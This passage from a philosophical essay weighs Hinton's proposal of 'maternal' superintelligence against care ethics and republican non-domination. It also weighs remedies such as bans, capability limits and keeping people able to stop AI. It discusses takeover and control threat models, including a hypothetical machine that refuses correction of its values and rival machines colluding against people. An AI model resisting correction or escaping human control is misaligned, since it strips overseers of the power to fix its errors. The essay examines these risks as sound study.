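The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran agrees and concludes that machines can at best simulate caring, and that a simulation guarantees nothing once incentives change. *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (TechNews, 2026) reports that the proposal has also divided cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of being or only a tool for prediction.

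Hinton's best reply is that people need protection more than sincerity. If a machine reliably kept them alive and well, they might not much mind whether it felt anything. Some human mothers neglect their children despite their biology, while many adoptive parents are devoted to theirs without having gone through pregnancy. Thagard's objection does show that nobody can assume machines will be as reliable as human mothers. Evolution favoured maternal care because children who received it were more likely to survive and have children of their own. Nothing comparable would maintain it in a machine, and machines that spent their resources on people might lose out to machines that did not.

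Kittay's work offers Thagard some support. She distinguishes care as labour, attitude and virtue, and she thinks the labour is never good care without the attitude, because a carer who is not openly responsive to someone will not understand what that person needs. Whether a machine could be responsive in this way without feeling anything is an open question. Her point is about the quality of care, though, and does not depend on the value of autonomy.

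Boran's main objection is that the proposal is sexist because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. She says it resembles an old habit of adding a woman to whatever dangerous system a patriarchal society has built. She also questions whether a maternal instinct exists, and argues that the real divide is between the small, privileged group who build AI and everyone else.

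Hinton could answer part of this by saying "parental" instead of "maternal", since his argument doesn't depend on the carer's sex. But he would still be describing a carer who wants nothing for herself. Kittay rejects that picture for human beings, arguing in *Love's Labor* that a carer may have to put off her own needs but that nobody should expect her to sacrifice them. A machine might have no needs to sacrifice. If it did, its makers would owe it an explanation for building it to serve others for ever.

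Boran's point about who builds AI would apply however Hinton worded his proposal. She wants governance and accountability, and thinks the metaphor helps the builders shift their responsibility onto an imaginary woman. Hinton can answer that he has also argued for regulation for years. But if his proposal worked, people would have to live with whatever idea of good mothering the builders had chosen.

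### What the instinct would aim at

It is hard to know what those builders should choose. Mothers disagree about sweets, bedtimes, religion and school. They also put their own children ahead of other people's, which would not guide a machine that regarded all eight billion people as its children. If a dam would save one town and drown another, an instinct to protect its children would not give the machine a principle for deciding between them.

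Professional carers face a version of this problem. *What is the problem of dependency?*, a study of people who care for adults and others with intellectual disabilities, groups their aims into "agentive", "equalizing" and "affirmative" goods. Experienced carers evidently do not share a single aim that a developer could copy. Kittay likewise thinks care depends on attention to a particular person, so nobody could write down all its requirements beforehand.

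A defender could say that no mother has had an exact definition of good mothering, and that most children turn out all right. A machine might learn from many examples of good care, as people do. But a human mother who gets something wrong can learn better from her own mother, a doctor or eventually the child. Hinton argues that a machine's care would be permanent because the machine would judge every change to it by the care it already had. If so, it would also tend to refuse when people tried to correct a mistake in that care. A machine that equated people's good with their safety, for example, might see any attempt to make it value their freedom as a threat to them.

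Mackenzie and other relational theorists of autonomy would also raise this objection. On their view, good protection helps people to run their own lives, so protection that left this out would rest on a mistaken idea of care. Hinton could accept their advice to include autonomy in the machine's goals, but somebody would still have to get those goals right before the machine became too strong to correct.

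### Babies who never grow up

Hinton's comparison of humans to babies covers only infancy. Adults who can farm, argue and govern themselves have reason to resent being treated as babies. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher, disagreed with the comparison and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

Kittay might seem to agree with Hinton. She thinks that philosophers who praise independence insult people like her daughter Sesha, whose life shows that someone can always be dependent and still live with dignity. A defender of AI mothers could ask why the same should not be true of everyone.

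On Kittay's account, what a carer provides counts as care only if it is appropriate to the person who receives it. Sesha needs somebody to feed and wash her, but a carer who treated a woman capable of running a business as though she needed the same would be failing to pay attention to her. Kittay also thinks that people who depend on others deserve cooperative and respectful relations rather than paternalism. So a machine that treated capable adults like small children would fail by the standards of care ethics as well as those of republicanism.

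The best defence of Hinton is that good mothers want their children to grow up. A machine with properly maternal instincts would teach people everything it could, let them make their own mistakes, and step in only to prevent a catastrophe. This would be far better than treating people as small children. But grown children are free of their mothers partly because they can earn their own living, lock their own front doors and call the police. If a man of forty has a mother who never interferes with him but owns his house and controls his money and food, she has not finished raising him until she hands these over, however good a mother she is otherwise. To finish raising people, a superintelligent mother would have to give them enough power to refuse her, and they would then be able to dismiss her.

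## Checks on power and refusal to build as remedies

Republican theorists accept power only if the people under it can contest it and, as a last resort, stop it. They would therefore not wait for a maternal superintelligence to give people the power to refuse it.

### What a check has to do

The nearest human equivalent of a keeper is a state, which also governs everybody and can overpower any one of its citizens. Pettit describes three powers by which a state could dominate people, and a remedy for each. A state has what he calls corralling power if it can stop people from leaving, and a constitution can remove that power by guaranteeing a right to leave. It has discriminatory power if it can single out people it dislikes. The remedy is the rule of law, which requires general, public and fairly stable laws and judges independent enough to apply them to the government itself. A state that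 treats everyone alike still has discretionary power if it can impose whatever laws it likes, so citizens must be able to vote officials out and contest their decisions in the courts, the media and the streets.

A keeper would have all these powers, and nobody could escape it by emigrating. Pettit does not blame existing states for the fact that everyone has to live under one of them, because this came about through history and no state chose it. People who built a keeper could not be excused on those grounds, because they would have chosen to create that situation.

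Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which make someone immune to a disease just by being in her blood. Laws protect people in this way because they inhibit the powerful, who can lose a case, an election or their liberty. A superintelligent keeper might hold elections and obey its own courts out of conscience, and life under it could look like life in a decent democracy, but it would be free to stop at any time.

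Somebody has to operate a check on power. Kolodny, following Thomas Simpson, objects that a people strong enough to control the state could also turn on any individual, so citizens would only exchange one master for another. Pettit answers that a people can act together only where it has a plan that gives each person a part and lets her expect the others to play theirs. Citizens have such a plan for voting out a government but not for persecuting a neighbour. Lovett gives the example of drivers, who jointly avoid collisions by keeping to the rules of the road but don't thereby gain a joint power to attack cyclists. A government could similarly limit an AI inspectorate by letting it halt projects but not run them.

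The same point should discourage anyone who hopes to bring down a keeper by refusing to cooperate. In the sixteenth century Étienne de La Boétie argued that if a despot's subjects keep him in power by paying taxes and obeying, they must be able to stop. Pettit calls this a fallacy, because people can stop together only if each has reason to expect the others to stop too, and under a despotism no plan gives them that reason. So human workers might pose little threat even to a superintelligence that still needed their labour, unless they had agreed beforehand how and when to stop working.

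### Refusing to build

Sparrow does not expect any check on a superintelligence to hold. He argues for this only briefly, because the writers he is answering already believe it. They worry about making the machine friendly because they expect it to outwit anyone who tries to limit its power. If they are right, the only reliable remedy is not to create that power. He suggests that the natural conclusion would be to treat work on AI like work on chemical or biological weapons, condemning it everywhere and prohibiting it under international law.

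Sparrow also finds a deep tension between the machine's freedom and ours. To stay free, people would have to determine what the machine could ever want, which would make them its masters if it were capable of being free. People can avoid dominating one another because they are similar enough in strength for the same laws to restrain them all, but no law could restrain a superintelligence strong enough to defy everyone.

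Pettit's draft suggests that people could dominate a machine without wronging it, since he accepts that domination matters only when natural persons suffer it. But he was contrasting people with companies and states, and a machine with experiences of its own would be a harder case. Refusing to build a superintelligence avoids the problem, because there would be no machine to dominate people or be dominated by them.

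Inventions need people to work on them and pay for them, so a technology that is possible may never be built. Sparrow makes this point in a footnote replying to the many people who think refusal is futile because anything that can be invented will be. The footnote observes that genetically modified, super-intelligent tapirs look no more impossible than super-intelligent machines, yet nobody worries about them. Nobody is funding their development either.

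People in the industry nevertheless often talk as if the matter were settled. Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, calls the belief that AI will sideline humans a "silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience that people share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good, and he urged his listeners to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), adapted from the lecture, gives his own views and not necessarily his employer's. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting someone at a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

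A ban on superintelligence would be harder to maintain than a ban on chemical weapons, because a single violation might defeat its purpose. If twenty groups could build a superintelligence, and each independently had a 5% chance of breaking the ban in a given decade, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64%. A republican can reply that even a ban that eventually failed would have given people more years without a master, and that governments could try to reduce both the number of capable groups and the chance that each breaks the ban.

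Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raises different objections in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Sparrow says that benefits would have to be spectacular to be worth the loss of freedom. The argument about authoritarian powers is strongest for machines that their owners can control, because a superintelligence that escaped everyone's control would be people's master whichever country had built it.

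In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. This is a good answer to the claim that disaster is bound to happen. It also answers the republican if careful work keeps the machine under control, but not if it only makes an uncontrollable machine kinder.

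Amodei wants companies to slow down, but a company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly doubt they can slow down safely by themselves, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. Anthropic has nevertheless promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the delay could grow.

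Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Amodei's proposal hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's proposal was like slowing to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate, and that the driver should stop. If dangerous models are six generations away, as he supposes, the six waiting periods would add only 84 days. Amodei fairly calls the plan a first small step and an experiment, but refusing to build can work as a remedy only if somebody is willing to stop.

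### Removing the conditions of exploitation

Goodin's account suggests other remedies. He argues that dependence is exploitable only when the parties have unequal power, the weaker one needs something, only the stronger one can supply it, and the stronger one has discretion over whether to do so. Removing any one of these conditions should therefore be enough to prevent exploitation.

Not building a superintelligence would keep machines from becoming far more powerful than people. A less drastic remedy is to limit how far machines may surpass people, as OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people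 became more capable. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But the proposal does not specify where that threshold lies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that did not comply.

Elon Musk has supported a different way to reduce the gap, by connecting human brains to computers. This might only move the inequality, since people without the technology could be at the mercy of both the machines and the people who have it. Even a complete ban on superintelligence would leave companies and governments with whatever power their present machines give them.

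People could remove their need for a superintelligence by keeping their own skills and supplies, which is feasible but expensive. Suppose a country stores enough food for one year but would need three years to train farmers, multiply seed and repair old machinery. It would have to store three times as much food or keep enough farms working all the time, even if a superintelligence grew food for a tenth of the price. Voters might tire of paying for this after a few decades in which nothing went wrong.

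People would also need to keep enough knowledge to run their own affairs, because stored supplies would do little to make up for losing it. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears nobody will understand finance, politics or science within five to twenty years.

Keeping farms run by humans would not make people self-sufficient, because they would depend on the farmers. In *Varieties of economic dependence*, Cockburn (2021) similarly says that welfare states rearrange economic dependence rather than create it. Depending on many farmers, none of whom is indispensable, is much better than depending on one keeper. People would not have to accept the keeper's terms or starve if it left, but a hostile keeper could still use force, for example by burning the fields.

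Several independent superintelligences would give people more than one source of what they need. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) says that commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But several systems might not be independent. If three systems each had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and their failures were unrelated, all three would fail in the same year once in a million years on average. If they shared a flaw with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling them all in a given year, a joint failure would be about a thousand times as likely. The systems might also cooperate against people, or the strongest might take over the rest.

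Even if the machines remained rivals, people who could choose between them would still have a master. The woman in Vrousalis's pit has two people offering to rescue her, and all she gains is a wage of two dollars a day instead of one. Pettit's mixed constitution also sets centres of power against one another, but citizens uphold the arrangement and can use it. People would have no such role if only the machines could restrain one another. Relying on rival machines also works against refusing to build, because a race between several companies makes it harder for any of them to stop.

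Binding rules, such as an unalterable duty to feed everybody, would remove the superintelligence's discretion. Enforcing them from outside would require someone stronger than the superintelligence, so they would have to be built into the machine. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes a letter of 29 November in which the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute said that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If that remained true of superintelligence, people could not count on the machine to follow the rules they wrote.

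If the machine did follow the rule, people would have a secure supply of food, but they could not refuse the machine and would have to live with any mistakes in the rule. A rule that people could amend would be better, though they would then need a way to make the machine accept their amendments, which brings back the problem of control.

### The reasons people gave in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train Claude. Under it, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during this phase of AI development. Anthropic's stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This reason concerns harm, so it supports human control as a way to catch errors, and would support it less strongly if people could one day be sure that a model's values were good.

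In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported in November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The reported argument is that once AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare handing over control to letting cars drive themselves once they are safer than human drivers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI.

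Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. As Castro reports, he said society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, and he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. An autocrat might decide more efficiently, but that would not justify giving up self-government. This objection is about control, and it would apply even if machines governed well. He also warned that if AI built its own successors with too little supervision, it might advance faster than people could control or adapt to, a concern about both control and harm.

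He distinguishes AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In February he had said that people would really want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and the obvious reason is safety. The distinction is sensible for a single task, but enough tasks together could amount to government. If machines drove every lorry, ran every hospital and managed every bank, and no human knew how to, they could impose their decisions on people without holding political office.

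Altman said in November that he wanted people to have agency over the future, and he and Brockman wrote in a post that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. Their reason again concerns control, and the commitment sounds much like Sparrow's. But in the same post they wrote that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, partly to keep people in control. Sparrow would say that nobody can have both a superintelligence and control over it. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Mills quotes no reason from him, so it is unclear whether harm or control concerned him more.

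The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave reasons of both kinds on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and said elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. He also wanted guardrails to keep AI out of the hands of "bad actors" and to let people step in when it goes wrong. His "always" goes further than Anthropic's constitution, whose wording concerns the present phase. The word makes sense if people have a claim to govern themselves, but it would be hard to justify if errors were the only reason for human control, because machines might one day make fewer errors than people.

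Neither Amodei nor Burnham offered a theory of freedom, and neither needed one for his purpose. A republican would ask them which humans should have control. A superintelligence that obeyed one company would be under human control, but everyone outside the company could still have a master. Burnham partly answered this question by referring to elected governments, and Amodei by referring to democratic processes.

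### Before, during and after

The available remedies depend on how far development has gone. Before a superintelligence exists, having one as a master is only a risk, so republicans need forecasts as much as anyone who fears harm does. They also have a complaint that does not depend on forecasts. If a few companies can decide by themselves whether everybody gets a master, people are already at those companies' mercy in this respect. Republicans can therefore demand public control over the decision to build while elections, courts and protests can still affect it. Vulnerability ethicists can demand evidence that the machine will not expose people to serious harm, and insist that people keep ways to live that do not depend on it.

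The next stage begins when a superintelligence exists and lasts as long as people can correct it. Republicans can now demand that people contest its decisions and stop it if necessary, and vulnerability ethicists can demand that somebody notice when it hurts people and repair the harm. Both demands require that people be able to manage without it. Every farm that closes makes stopping it more dangerous, until people who have the right to switch it off would starve if they did.

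A practical test would be to make a region do without the machine for a week every year. If its hospitals and shops could not cope, people would learn that they had become too dependent while they could still do something about it. The test would show much less about the machine's power, because a machine that could refuse to stop might stop anyway if a week's pause made no difference to it. People might therefore lose the ability to make it stop without noticing, which is a strong reason to decide beforehand how far they will go.

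Once people can no longer correct the machine, only the machine can meet the republican demand that it give up its power or submit to human control. A promise not to interfere would not be enough, because the machine could break it. Courage would not free people either. On Kolodny's account, as Pettit reads it, someone can end her subordination to a stronger person by refusing to submit to him. People could likewise refuse to flatter the machine, and might think better of themselves for refusing, but it could interfere with them as easily as before.

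Vulnerability ethics would give people more to ask for from day to day. If the superintelligence could have duties, people could appeal to them when asking for food, medicine, warning before it changed anything they relied on, and room to run their own lives. But they could not enforce these duties. They could only hope that the superintelligence could recognise their need as a reason to act, as a prisoner may hope for decency from an unsupervised guard.

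A keeper could grant all these requests and still be a keeper. To grant the republican request, it would have to give people the means to stop it and ensure that it could never take those means back.
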